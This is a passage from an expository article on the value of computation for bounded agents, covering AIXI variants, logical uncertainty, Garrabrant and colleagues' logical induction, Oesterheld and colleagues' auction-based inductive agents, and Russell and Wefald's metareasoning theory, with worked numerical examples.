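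It isn't clear how much this failure matters, because an adversary chose the actions in the proof and joint AIXI might never choose such actions itself. Wyeth and Hutter also show that rescaling the mixture into a proper probability distribution lets it learn any deterministic environment, even when an adversary chooses the actions. But joint AIXI still plans by exact maximization over its later actions, so the argument about buying a processor applies to it too.

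Another variant, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and it plans only one step ahead. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute built reflective AIXI, which goes further towards including the agent in its own hypotheses. Its hypotheses include programs that can consult a special kind of oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary program can settle. The agent can consult the same oracle, so its behaviour is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, and those environments can contain agents of the same kind. Some of these oracles are limit computable, so there is a procedure that approaches reflective AIXI's behaviour over time.

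Wyeth and Hutter think highly of reflective AIXI, but they consider its still-unbounded computing a serious limitation. They say it is unclear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement and leave this as a research question. An agent that can represent its own hardware may have reason to protect it, but with unbounded computing it still has no reason to add hardware to help it think.

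## Logical uncertainty: probabilities for facts that could be calculated

An agent can gain from thinking only if it doesn't already know what it will conclude. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement that logic or calculation can settle but the agent hasn't worked out. Someone betting on a distant digit of π has this kind of uncertainty, as does someone wondering whether 8,051 is prime. The question about 8,051 is a convenient test for theories of logical uncertainty because most people can't see the answer at once, but a few lines of school algebra settle it.

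### What a probability of 1/10 means

The digits of π are fixed, but MacFie gives a probability in mathematics the same meaning as a probability of rain, which is the odds at which a person would accept a bet. If someone gives a probability of 1/10 to the claim that a distant digit is 7, she thinks 0.10 is a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true. If she then learns only that the digit is odd, five possibilities remain and the fair price rises to 0.20.

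MacFie argues that we can usefully judge a method that answers many mathematical questions, but not a probability for one question on its own, because the best answer to a single question is always the truth, and anyone might hit on that by luck. On this view, 0.10 can be fair even though the ticket is certainly worth either 1 or 0.

Suppose a method has to give, for each of many digits, a probability $x$ that the digit is 7. Its penalty is $(1-x)^2$ when the digit is 7 and $x^2$ when it isn't. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, answering 0.1 every time gives an average penalty of $0.1 \times 0.81 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.09$. Always answering 0 gives an average of 0.1, and always answering 0.5 gives 0.25. Only a method that can pick out some of the 7s can average less than 0.09, and as far as anyone knows that requires computing the digits.

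The result depends on which questions we include and how we weight them. MacFie points out that if we judged methods by their worst case, the best one would assign probability 1/2 to everything it couldn't solve exactly.

### Why probability theory forbids it

The rules of probability allow a mathematical claim only a probability of 0 or 1, as with the bet on a binary digit of π. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) give an example in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that fact, so the agent must be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

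The usual defence of these rules is that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Someone who gives 8,051 a probability of 0.58 of being prime would pay 0.58 for a ticket that pays 1 if the number is prime. It isn't, so she loses 0.58 in every possible state of the world. But a bookmaker can arrange such a loss just by knowing a logical fact that the customer doesn't, a point Garrabrant and colleagues attribute to the philosopher Ellery Eells. The loss may show only that the bookmaker has done a calculation she hasn't.

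In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), Savage doubted that the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He added that if the remedy lay in how people use the theory, somebody still needed to explain that use.

### Probabilities that change by thinking

The statistician I. J. Good had already proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners in 1950. He later described probabilities that can change through thinking alone, which he called "evolving" and then "dynamic." In 1977 he applied the idea to computer chess, where a program's assessment of a position changes as it searches, although the position stays the same.

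The number 8,051 shows how such a probability might change. By the prime number theorem, about one in $\ln N$ numbers near a large number $N$ is prime, which is about one in nine near 8,051. Each check below rules out some divisors, which eliminates many composite numbers but no primes of this size.

| What the person has worked out | Probability that 8,051 is prime |
|---|---|
| Only its approximate size | 0.11 |
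| It ends in 1, so 2 and 5 don't divide it | 0.28 |
| Its digits add up to 14, so 3 doesn't divide it | 0.42 |
| 7, 11 and 13 don't divide it | 0.58 |
| $8051 = 90^2 - 7^2 = (90-7)(90+7) = 83 \times 97$ | 0 |

She was right to become more confident over the first four rows, even though this took her further from the truth.

These figures come from a rule of thumb that is not fully coherent. If she ruled out every prime up to 89, the rule would give 0.91, but a number of this size with no prime divisor up to 89 is certainly prime. A general theory would have to specify which probabilities are reasonable at each stage and how to update them from one stage to the next, including for questions where no result like the prime number theorem is available.

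### Coherence over a limited set of sentences

Ian Hacking proposed weaker axioms in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967). The ordinary axioms depend on what is logically possible, and he replaced this with what is possible as far as the person knows. He did not assume that people know everything that follows from what they know. The person with 8,051 may know that it equals $90^2 - 7^2$ and know how to factor a difference of squares, but not have thought to combine the two. Hacking's approach is meant to let her keep her probability of 0.58 until she does.

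Axioms that allow this are hard to write. Suppose the axioms require $P(A) \le P(B)$ whenever she knows that $A$ implies $B$. Then her probabilities must respect a whole proof as soon as she knows each step separately, which is the same problem that Elga and Rayo found with obvious entailments.

One way to avoid this problem is to leave some of the steps out of the theory. In *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), the logician Haim Gaifman required coherence only over a limited set of sentences that the agent is considering, and only with respect to the deductions available to the agent. For example, the set might contain "8,051 is prime" and "8,051 has a prime divisor below 90". The agent knows that exactly one of these is true, so it must give them probabilities that add up to 1, such as 0.58 and 0.42. The sentence "83 × 97 = 8,051"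 is not in the set, so it doesn't force the probability that 8,051 is prime to be 0.

The trouble comes when she finds the factorization. She would normally revise her probabilities by conditioning on what she has learned:

$$P(\text{prime} \mid \text{factorization}) = \frac{P(\text{prime and factorization})}{P(\text{factorization})}$$

But the factorization had no probability before she thought of it, so she can't apply the formula. She has to adopt a new assignment over a larger set. Coherence requires the new probability that 8,051 is prime to be 0, but it doesn't determine whether her opinion about 8,053 should change too.

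She could assign probabilities in advance to what she might discover. There are 18 primes from 17 to 89, and she could give each one a probability of being the smallest divisor. If she gave 17 a probability of about 0.06 and then found that it did not divide 8,051, conditioning would raise the probability that 8,051 is prime from 0.58 to about 0.62. Each trial division would then be an ordinary piece of evidence. But her list would not include the shortcut of writing 8,051 as $90^2 - 7^2$ unless she had already thought of it, and for a number of a hundred digits the list of possible divisors would be far too long to write down.

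An agent needs probabilities of this kind to estimate the value of a computation before running it, because that value is a probability-weighted average over the possible results. If the sentences the agent is considering don't include those results, it can't calculate the average.

Weaker axioms, which require $P(A) \le P(B)$ only once someone has proved that $A$ implies $B$, also permit too much. Garrabrant and colleagues object that these axioms leave open what the probabilities should be before the proof. Under them, she could assign 0.01 or 0.99 as readily as 0.58 before she finds the factors.

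The logician George Boolos had a similar worry about an example of Kurt Gödel's, which MacFie discusses. Gödel considered the claim that, for every $n$, there is a digit other than 0 between the $n$-th and the $n^2$-th digits of π, and thought its probability approaches 1 as one verifies it for larger $n$. Boolos asked at what $n$ the probability would pass 0.999, and whether that question made sense.

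### Worlds in which arithmetic is false

The alternative is to keep the ordinary rules and add more worlds. Halpern and Pass did this when they allowed states in which a composite number counts as prime, and the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka had defended such "impossible possible worlds" in 1975. If the worlds in which 8,051 is prime have a total weight of 0.58, the probability that 8,051 is prime is 0.58. Finding a proof then eliminates the worlds that conflict with it, as any other observation would. The agent can also average over what it might discover, so it can give a computation a positive value.

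It is hard to decide which impossible worlds to include. Suppose that every combination of true and false for the sentences "83 × 97 = 8,051" and "8,051 is prime" counts as a world, and that the four worlds have equal weight. The probability that 8,051 is prime is then 1/2. After the agent learns the factorization, two worlds remain, and 8,051 is prime in one of them, so the probability is still 1/2. Learning the factorization lowers the probability only if we exclude the world in which both sentences are true, and to exclude it we must already know that they conflict.

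Excluding only the obviously impossible worlds brings back the same problem, because if every world obeys every one-step inference, 8,051 is composite in all of them. A world in which it is prime must therefore break some simple step, for example by making 83 × 97 equal 8,053 or by allowing a product of two whole numbers greater than 1 to be prime. Someone who seriously wonders whether 8,051 is prime may reject each of these worlds as soon as she hears it described. We could instead admit worlds whose contradictions take more than, say, ten steps to prove, but that number is arbitrary, and finding out which worlds qualify takes computation.

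Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, assumed that an agent knows every truth of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", but can be unsure of other logical facts. He wanted to explain how a theory can gain support from facts that scientists already knew. For example, Einstein found in 1915 that general relativity accounted for a drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured decades earlier. The new information was that the theory implied the drift. Garber therefore treated "A implies B" as a separate sentence that an agent could be unsure about. He had to add a condition to connect this sentence with its meaning, so that B holds whenever A and "A implies B" both do.

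Garber's agents still know every truth of propositional logic. For any number, the rules of long multiplication in binary can be written as a propositional formula with a letter for each digit of two possible factors. Some assignment of true and false to the letters satisfies the formula unless the number is prime. The agents would therefore know the factors of any number presented in this form, including the numbers that protect encrypted messages.

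Some theorists use only worlds that correspond to complete, consistent mathematical theories. An agent can then be uncertain about statements that the axioms leave undecided. But the axioms of arithmetic imply that 8,051 is composite, so it is composite in every such world.

Garrabrant and colleagues let the set of worlds shrink as a theorem prover establishes more. A world is any assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent in propositional logic with what has been proved so far, so nobody has to judge which contradictions are obvious. The set of worlds still doesn't determine the probabilities. *Logical Induction* (2016) also requires that no efficient trader can profit from them without limit.

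### The ideal agent as a standard

Defenders of the ordinary rules can reply that the ideal agent is a standard, not a description of anyone. For Garber, Bayesian theory can set this standard either by describing an "ideal learning machine" or by acting as a "thought police" that corrects people when they depart from the rules. He regards the two as interchangeable because the ideal learner is someone the police never have to correct.

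This is a good answer to the complaint that real people are not logically omniscient. People also make mistakes in arithmetic, and nobody takes that as a reason to change arithmetic. The standard also explains why the person should drop her probability from 0.58 to 0 when she finds the factors of 8,051.

This standard doesn't help her before she finds the factors. The ideal probability is 0 from the start, so telling her to get as close to it as possible amounts to telling her to factor the number. The standard also rewards luck. Under the penalty used above for digits of π, her careful 0.58 gets a penalty of 0.34, while someone who says 0.01 because he dislikes the number gets only 0.0001. To tell good reasoning from luck, we have to compare methods over many questions, as MacFie does, and count the computation each method uses. Otherwise the best method is always to compute the answer,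 however long it takes. The ideal agent can't show us how much that computation is worth, because it would pay nothing for a calculator.

Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory, even one built for limited agents, could tell us how best to spend ten hours of computing on any given problem, or what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproven claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. They ask only that an agent learn from a long series of decisions. If it can't predict distant binary digits of π better than chance, it must eventually treat them as coin tosses, but it may start out with quite different odds, so this guarantee doesn't protect someone who bets only once.

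## Logical induction: beliefs that improve as computation continues

A program could end up with the right probability for every theorem by giving each sentence a probability of 0 until it finds a proof, then switching to 1. This wouldn't help it bet on a digit of π it hasn't calculated yet. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted probabilities that become reasonable before the program finds a proof. In their 2016 construction, a program treats its probabilities as market prices and revises them every day. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to all the sentences of a formal language and revises them so that no efficient trader can profit without limit by trading at those prices.

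### Shares in sentences

A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will both buy and sell shares. A reasoner that isn't logically omniscient, like the customer who bought a ticket on 8,051, can lose money to someone who has done the calculation. The theory allows such losses as long as no fast program can keep profiting from them forever.

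A market is a sequence of price lists $P_1, P_2, \dots$, one for each day, and $P_n(\phi)$ is the price of the sentence $\phi$ on day $n$. The reasoner writes out its prices to keep what it already believes separate from what it could work out. For example, most people can work out whether a long sum of ones is even, but they have to count first.

A second program, the deductive process, proves theorems. Let $D_n$ be the set of theorems it has proved by day $n$. In the standard example, $D_n$ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most $n$ characters. The reasoner can read this list, but it tries to assign probabilities to sentences long before they appear on it.

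### What a trader can do

A trader is also a program. On day $n$, it produces a set of orders, which may depend on all the prices up to and including that day's. It must run in time polynomial in $n$, so the number of steps it takes can grow from day to day like $n^2$ or $n^{10}$, but not like $2^n$.

In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the day's prices are 0.90 for "1 + 1 = 2", 0.05 for "1 + 1 ≠ 2" and 0.98 for Goldbach's conjecture. A trader buys four shares in the first sentence, sells three in the second and sells one in the third, at a net cost of 2.47. After the deductive process proves that 1 + 1 = 2, the four shares are worth 4 and the trader owes nothing on the second sentence. Its profit is 0.53 if Goldbach's conjecture is true, because it then owes 1 on the share it sold, and 1.53 if the conjecture is false.

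A trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. Without this rule, some sentences would have no workable price. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price today is below 0.5. Traders should buy it if the price is below 0.5 and sell it otherwise. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 0.5 would want to trade at every price. If its orders change continuously from buying to selling, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

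What a trader's holdings are worth can depend on sentences that nobody has settled. The theory therefore values the holdings in every world that is still possible, given the theorems proved so far. Let $T_i$ be the shares and cash the trader gains or gives up on day $i$, and let $W$ be a world. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

$$\Big\{\,W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\; W \text{ consistent with } D_n \Big\}$$

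has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader risks only a fixed amount, while its possible winnings grow without limit.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.5 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most 5 and gains 0.5 a day from then on, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that the deductive process never proves individually. If it buys ten shares in $\phi$ at 0.2 and ten in $\psi$ at 0.3, it spends 5. Once the deductive process proves "$\phi$ or $\psi$", these shares are worth at least 10 in every remaining world.

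A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. Polynomial time is a convenient choice, and the theory also works with other limits. Traders with less computing time are easier to guard against, so a stricter limit gives an inductor that runs faster but detects fewer patterns.

### Setting prices that no trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can satisfy the criterion for any deductive process. On each day $n$, their program does the following:

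1. It takes the first $n$ traders from a list of all polynomial-time traders.
2. It runs copies of each trader with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and cuts back any order that could cost a copy more than its budget in a world that is still possible.
3. It scales the copies' orders down, so that the most they can lose together is finite, and adds them up into the orders of one combined trader.
4. It looks for prices at which the combined trader can't gain, and publishes them as the prices for the day.

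In the last step, the program can always find prices that suit the orders, even though the orders depend on the prices. For a single sentence, let $T(p)$ be the number of shares the combined trader wants at price $p$, negative if it wants to sell. Suppose a rule changes the price from $p$ to $p + T(p)$, or to 0 or 1 if the result falls outside that range. Because $T$ is continuous, the rule must leave at least one price unchanged. For many sentences at once, this follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

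At such a price, the trader either wants no shares, is buying at a price of 1, or is selling at a price of 0. If the share turns out to be worth $w$, the trader's gain is $T(p)(w - p)$, which is never positive in any of these cases. For example, a trader who buys a share at 1 can't make money, because the share never pays more than 1.

The program only needs to find these prices approximately. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) gives a compact version in which the program tries fractions one after another until the error on day $t$ is at most $1/2^t$. The errors add up to at most 1 over all days, so the combined trader's total gain stays bounded.

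This protects the market from every trader on the list. If one of them could exploit the prices, a copy with a large enough budget would make unlimited gains, while the other copies' combined losses would be finite. The combined trader would then also make unlimited gains, which the choice of prices rules out.

### The price of a digit of π

The $n$-th digit of π makes a poor test for day $n$, because a polynomial-time trader can calculate it by then. Let $\phi_n$ instead be the sentence "digit number $2^n$ of π is a 7". On day 30, this concerns digit number 1,073,741,824, and nobody knows a way to find digit number $2^n$ in a number of steps polynomial in $n$. (Garrabrant and colleagues use positions that grow much faster still.)

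The early prices can be anything. Suppose only two traders bet on these digits. One orders $1 - 10p$ shares at price $p$, so it buys below 0.1 and sells above. The other orders $1 - 2p$ shares, so it buys below 0.5. Their orders cancel at a price of 1/6, or about 0.17, where the second trader buys two thirds of a share from the first. It pays 0.11 and gets back 0.07 on average if a tenth of the digits are 7s, so a budget of 1 would last about 23 such bets. As the second trader runs out of money, the program cuts back that trader's orders and the price moves to 0.1.

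The general theorem depends on what it means for a sequence to look random to efficient traders. A sequence of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency $p$ if a fraction $p$ of them are true in the long run, and if the same fraction holds in every infinite selection that an efficient program can make, even with the help of the market's prices. For any such sequence that an efficient program can write down, and whose sentences the axioms all settle,

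$$P_n(\phi_n) \to p \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$

If the digits of π look random in this sense, which nobody has proved, the price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$ approaches 0.1. If an efficient program could pick out a set of digits of which 12% were 7s, the prices of the corresponding $\phi_n$ would have to approach 0.12, because otherwise a trader could profit from the difference.

The price of each particular sentence later moves away from 0.1. If the shortest proof that settles $\phi_{30}$ has about $2^{30}$ characters, the deductive process finds it after about a billion days. The price $P_m(\phi_{30})$ then approaches 0 or 1 as the day $m$ increases, while $P_n(\phi_n)$, which concerns a new digit each day, approaches 0.1.

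### What the criterion guarantees

The price of every sentence converges. That is, the limit

$$P_\infty(\phi) = \lim_{n \to \infty} P_n(\phi)$$

exists for every $\phi$. If a price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy each time it was low and sell each time it was high, gaining at least 0.2 per cycle.

The limiting prices also obey the rules of probability. Every theorem has a limiting price of 1, and every sentence that the axioms refute has a limiting price of 0. If the axioms imply that $\phi$ and $\psi$ can't both be true, then $P_\infty(\phi \text{ or } \psi) = P_\infty(\phi) + P_\infty(\psi)$. These are the probabilities of a logically omniscient agent. A logical inductor's prices approach them as it computes, so more computation can always make its prices more accurate.

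For a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute, the limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price of such a sentence fell towards 0. A trader could buy one share when the price dropped below 0.50, another when it dropped below 0.25, and so on. It would never spend more than 1 in total but would collect an unlimited number of shares, each worth 1 in the worlds where the sentence is true.

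Gödel thought the probability of his claim about the non-zero digits of π approaches 1 as one verifies more cases. But if the axioms don't settle the claim, the probability a logical inductor assigns to it stays below some fixed number less than 1, however many cases are verified. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can both be coherent in the limit and become certain of every universal claim whose cases are all true.

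#### Patterns before proofs

Suppose an efficient program can write down a sequence of theorems $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ that may be very hard to prove. Then

$$P_n(\phi_n) \to 1.$$

This holds however fast the proofs grow. Suppose the deductive process needs one day to prove the first theorem, 10 days for the second and 100 for the third, so that the tenth takes a billion days. From some point on, the inductor still assigns the $n$-th theorem a probability close to 1 by day $n$.

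For example, suppose a slow computer program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms don't prove this in general. Running the program on any particular input proves it for that input. The sentence "on input $n$ the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, so its price on day $n$ approaches 1. If the price kept dropping below 0.9, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and make a profit of at least 0.1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

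The inductor also learns relationships between sentences whose truth it can't predict. The sum of its day-$n$ prices for "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" approaches 1 as $n$ grows, even if nobody can tell which sentence is true. Someone wondering what the smallest divisor of 8,051 is would likewise want her probabilities for the possible answers to sum to 1.

#### Beliefs about later beliefs

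The inductor is itself a program, so "the price of $\phi$ on day 1,000 will be above 0.3" is a mathematical sentence with a price of its own. From the prices of such sentences, the inductor can calculate the price it expects on a later day. Write $E_n$ for an expectation calculated from the prices on day $n$, and let $f(n)$ be a later day whose date is not too hard to calculate. For any sequence of sentences that an efficient program can write down,

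$$P_n(\phi_n) - E_n\big[P_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\big] \to 0.$$

The current price approaches the expected later price. In the example of the digits of π, an inductor that expects to know the answer by day $f(n)$ expects the price then to be close to 1 with probability 0.1 and close to 0 with probability 0.9, which averages to about 0.1. This resembles Skyrms's condition on learning, and an inductor can meet it while still expecting to change its mind, which an omniscient agent cannot do.

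The theorem on self-trust says, roughly, that if the inductor learned that its later probability for a sentence would be above $p$, it would now give the sentence a probability of at least about $p$. Formally,

$$E_n\big[\mathbf{1}(\phi_n)\cdot I_n\big] \;\gtrsim\; p_n \cdot E_n\big[I_n\big].$$

Here $\mathbf{1}(\phi_n)$ is 1 if $\phi_n$ is true and 0 otherwise. The quantity $I_n$ is 0 if the later price is at most $p_n$, rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the price goes from $p_n$ to $p_n + \delta_n$, and is 1 above that. The symbol $\gtrsim$ means that any amount by which the left side falls below the right side shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

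The rise is gradual because some sentences refer to their own prices. Let $\phi_n$ be "the price of $\phi_n$ on day $f(n)$ will be below 0.5". If that price is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so the inductor should not defer to its later opinion. With the gradual rise, the inductor trusts its later opinions except where the truth of such a sentence depends on a tiny difference in price. This self-trust matters to the value of thinking because an agent that distrusted its later opinions might refuse to spend computation on them.

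### What logical induction does not give

All these guarantees concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we change its prices on any finite number of days. We could even set every price to 0 on each of the first billion days. The theorems guarantee that the prices eventually stay within any chosen distance of the right values, but they give no bound on how long this takes. So someone who has to bet today can't rely on the criterion to ensure that today's price is sensible.

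The algorithm is also far too slow to use. "Logical Induction" calls it impractical and lists efficiency among its unmet aims. The paper proves that the algorithm exists and has the properties described, which shows that the criterion is consistent and computable.

The theory also does not assign a value to a particular computation. In the earlier bet on a digit of π, calculating the digit was worth 0.8. A logical inductor could eventually supply the probability of 0.1 used in that figure. But it has no measure of the resources the calculation would use to compare with 0.8, and it cannot choose to calculate one digit instead of another. It works through its traders in a fixed order, regardless of whether the results are useful to anyone.

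Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh add two criticisms that are more philosophical. Logical induction assumes a formal theory without explaining why a reasoner should trust it. It also makes no special use of the words "for all" and "there exists", so it does little to explain how the probability of a general claim should relate to the probabilities of its cases.

They propose a different market, in which traders pay to play a game about a sentence. Someone who holds a share in "there is an $x$ with property $P$" may exchange it for a share in the claim that some member of a finite set of their choosing has the property. For "every $x$ has property $P$", an opponent picks the set. The exchanges continue until a calculation or an observation can settle the remaining claim. The drawback is that traders no longer have an incentive to move the price to their probability for the sentence. The price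 reflects what they could win by playing, which also depends on whether they can find a suitable example.

### Learning to decide

A logical inductor has no rule for action. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that combining its probabilities with utilities and taking the action with the highest expected utility fails, for a reason Garrabrant had pointed out. To compare two actions, the agent needs to know what would happen if it took each of them. Suppose the prices wrongly imply that accepting a certain kind of bet always loses. The agent then never accepts one, so it never sees the result, and no trader can make money by correcting the mistake. The agent could avoid this by sometimes acting at random, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think a theory of rationality should require it.

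Their own theory deals directly with decisions, without using probabilities. In each round $t$, the agent chooses from a finite set of options and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. It also gives an estimate $e_t$ of the reward it will get. The theory assigns no reward to options the agent doesn't take. It compares the agent with a list of hypotheses, which are programs that output a recommended option in each round and a promised reward $h_t$ for taking it.

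A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two requirements. The first is that it doesn't overestimate its rewards on average in the long run:

$$\limsup_{T \to \infty}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t - r_t) \le 0.$$

The second concerns any hypothesis that promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds. The agent may keep rejecting it only if it has good evidence against it. It has to test the hypothesis by following its recommendation in some set of rounds $M$, and the hypothesis's record,

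$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T}(r_t - h_t),$$

must fall without limit over the rounds $T$ in which the agent rejects it.

Suppose that in each round t an agent chooses between a sure payment of 0.6 and a payment equal to binary digit number $2^t$ of π, which is 1 or 0. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises 0.6. The sure payment is always exactly 0.6, so the hypothesis's record never falls, and the agent can reject it only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent's estimate is at least 0.6, and since the agent may not overestimate, its average reward must reach 0.6 as well. If the agent can't predict the digits, it can do this only by taking the sure payment almost every time.

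Suppose the sure payment drops to 0.4. A hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.49 receives 0.5 on average when the agent tests it, so its record rises. The agent has to raise its estimate to at least 0.49 and then take the digit often enough to earn that much. The argument doesn't assign a probability to any digit of π.

#### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis recommends an action, predicts its reward, and bids that amount, or all its wealth if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that predicts too much loses its wealth and influence. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance so that none is permanently excluded.

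In one version, the $i$-th hypothesis receives an allowance of $1/(n\,i^2)$ in round $n$. The agent's average overestimate is at most the total allowance divided by the number of rounds, or about 0.012 after 1,000 rounds, so it becomes fairly small within a reasonable time.

Finding good hypotheses can take much longer. If the third hypothesis on the list had only its allowance to spend, it could bid 0.5 after about 50 rounds, while the tenth would need about $3 \times 10^{21}$ rounds unless it first won some auctions with lower bids. A different schedule would change these figures, but the theory gives no general limit on how long an agent may overlook a good hypothesis.

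The auction itself takes little computation compared with logical induction. If every hypothesis runs within some time limit, the agent needs to exceed that limit only by a factor that can grow as slowly as we like. The agent can't run within the limit itself, because some hypothesis could then copy its calculation, promise a reward of 1 and always recommend an option other than the one the agent chooses. The agent could never test that hypothesis, because testing it means choosing what it recommends.

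The theory also handles a problem that has no consistent solution for an omniscient agent. One option pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent would know its choice in advance, but whichever option it was going to take, the other would be worth more. So it can't both know its choice and choose the better option. The bounded agent considers a hypothesis that recommends the first option and predicts a payoff of 0.5. This prediction is always correct, so the agent learns to take the first option almost every time.

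#### Paying for a computation

An agent of this kind can learn from experience that a computation is worth paying for. Suppose the choice between 0.6 and a digit of π has a third option, which is to pay 0.05 for someone else to calculate the digit and then collect the better payment. This yields 0.95 when the digit is 1 and 0.55 when it is 0, for an average of 0.75. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an option's rewards look random to the agent and have an average that is easy to calculate, the agent's long-run average reward is at least equal to that average. If the agent can't predict the digits itself, it can average only 0.6 without the calculation, so to reach 0.75 it has to buy the calculation almost every time.

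The agent learns this only because the benefit arrives in the same round as the fee. The theory deals with agents that maximize only the reward from their present decision. If the agent could instead buy a computer that cost 0.05 now and improved only its later choices, the two requirements would give it no reason to buy.

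## The value of a single computation

An agent with a decision to make, unlike a logical inductor, has to choose which computations to do. Sezener describes a chess player whose clock is running. The player can look further into the pawn move she already favours, examine a bishop move, search the board for something she has overlooked, or stop thinking and play. To choose well, she needs some idea of what each piece of thinking is worth before she does it.

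The value of a computation is how much doing it before acting is expected to improve the decision, minus the value of the time and other resources it uses. In 1968, J. E. Matheson applied Howard's theory of information value to computation, and I. J. Good independently proposed using the same idea to control a chess program's search. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the theory in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991).

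### Whether to look into option B

Suppose an agent can take option A, which is worth 5, or option B, which is worth either 0 or 8. The value of B follows from things the agent knows, but it hasn't done the calculation and thinks the two values equally likely. If it has to act at once, B has an expected utility of 4, so it takes A and gets 5. If it does the calculation first, it will take B when it finds an 8 and A when it finds a 0, so it expects

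$$0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 5 = 6.5.$$

The calculation improves the decision by 1.5 on average. If doing the calculation subtracts 1 from the payoff, the agent should do it and expects to come out 0.5 ahead. If it subtracts 2, the agent should take A without thinking further.

In general, let $b$ be the agent's belief state, meaning its current probabilities, and let $b'$ be its belief state after computation $k$. If $k$ is the last computation before the agent acts, its value is

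$$VOC_1(k,b) = E_{b'}\Big[\max_a E(U \mid a, b')\Big] - \max_a E(U \mid a, b) - \text{cost}(k).$$

This is the value of information, with the result of a calculation in place of an observation, minus the cost of the calculation. Russell and Wefald's full definition is the expected improvement from doing $k$ and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of $k$ and all the computations that follow. For an omniscient agent, $b'$ is always the same as $b$, so the value of a computation is never greater than the negative of its cost.

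The definition takes the agent's probabilities for the possible results as given and leaves it to a theory of logical uncertainty to supply them.

### When thinking takes time

Eric Horvitz's earlier version came out of work on medical software. His 1987 conference paper, *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (put online as Horvitz, 2013), divides the value of a computation into the benefit of better information to the decision and the losses from obtaining it, including those from delay. His example is a system that monitors an intensive-care patient who is gasping for breath. The longer the system computes, the more precisely it can estimate the probability of a condition that calls for a costly treatment. But any given answer is worth less the later it comes. The net value of computing therefore rises to a peak and then falls, and the system should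 stop at the peak. If the patient's condition becomes more urgent, the peak comes sooner, and a quick, crude method can become better than a more accurate one.

In *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989) gave the system a probability distribution over the probability it would report if it had time to finish calculating. Suppose a ventilator is the right choice if the probability of respiratory failure is above 0.4, and the system's current estimate is 0.3. If the finished calculation is equally likely to give 0.1 or 0.5, according to that distribution, more computing might change the treatment. If the only possible results are 0.25 and 0.35, more computing is useless, because the patient does without the ventilator in both cases.

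Halpern and Pass's "value of computational information" is what an agent should pay to be told something before it chooses a program, as in their prime-number problem. By contrast, Russell and Wefald's quantity applies to a step the agent can take itself while deliberating. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) distinguishes models in which computing lowers an agent's utility from models that limit how much the agent can compute but subtract nothing within that limit.

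### The metalevel decision problem

A metalevel decision problem is the problem of choosing which computation to do next, or whether to stop and act. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, stated it as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves from state to state and collects rewards. It has these parts:

- The states are lists of the results the agent has obtained so far. Each list determines a belief state.
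- The actions are the available computations, together with one action that means "stop".
- After a computation, the agent moves to a new state that includes the result. The probability of each result depends on the earlier results.
- Each computation has a reward of $-c$, where $c$ is its cost. Stopping has a reward equal to the expected utility of whichever real action then looks best.

A metalevel policy specifies what to do in each state. If the agent stops after $N$ computations in state $S_N$, and $\mu_i(S_N)$ is the expected utility of action $i$ in that state, then the value of the policy is

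$$E\Big[\max_i \mu_i(S_N) - cN\Big].$$

The agent can also have a deadline, in which case each state has to record how much time is left.

Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by $c$, the utility deducted for each computation. Perfect information means knowing exactly what every option is worth. In the example of A and B, it is worth 1.5, so if $c$ is 0.5, the best policy does at most three computations on average.

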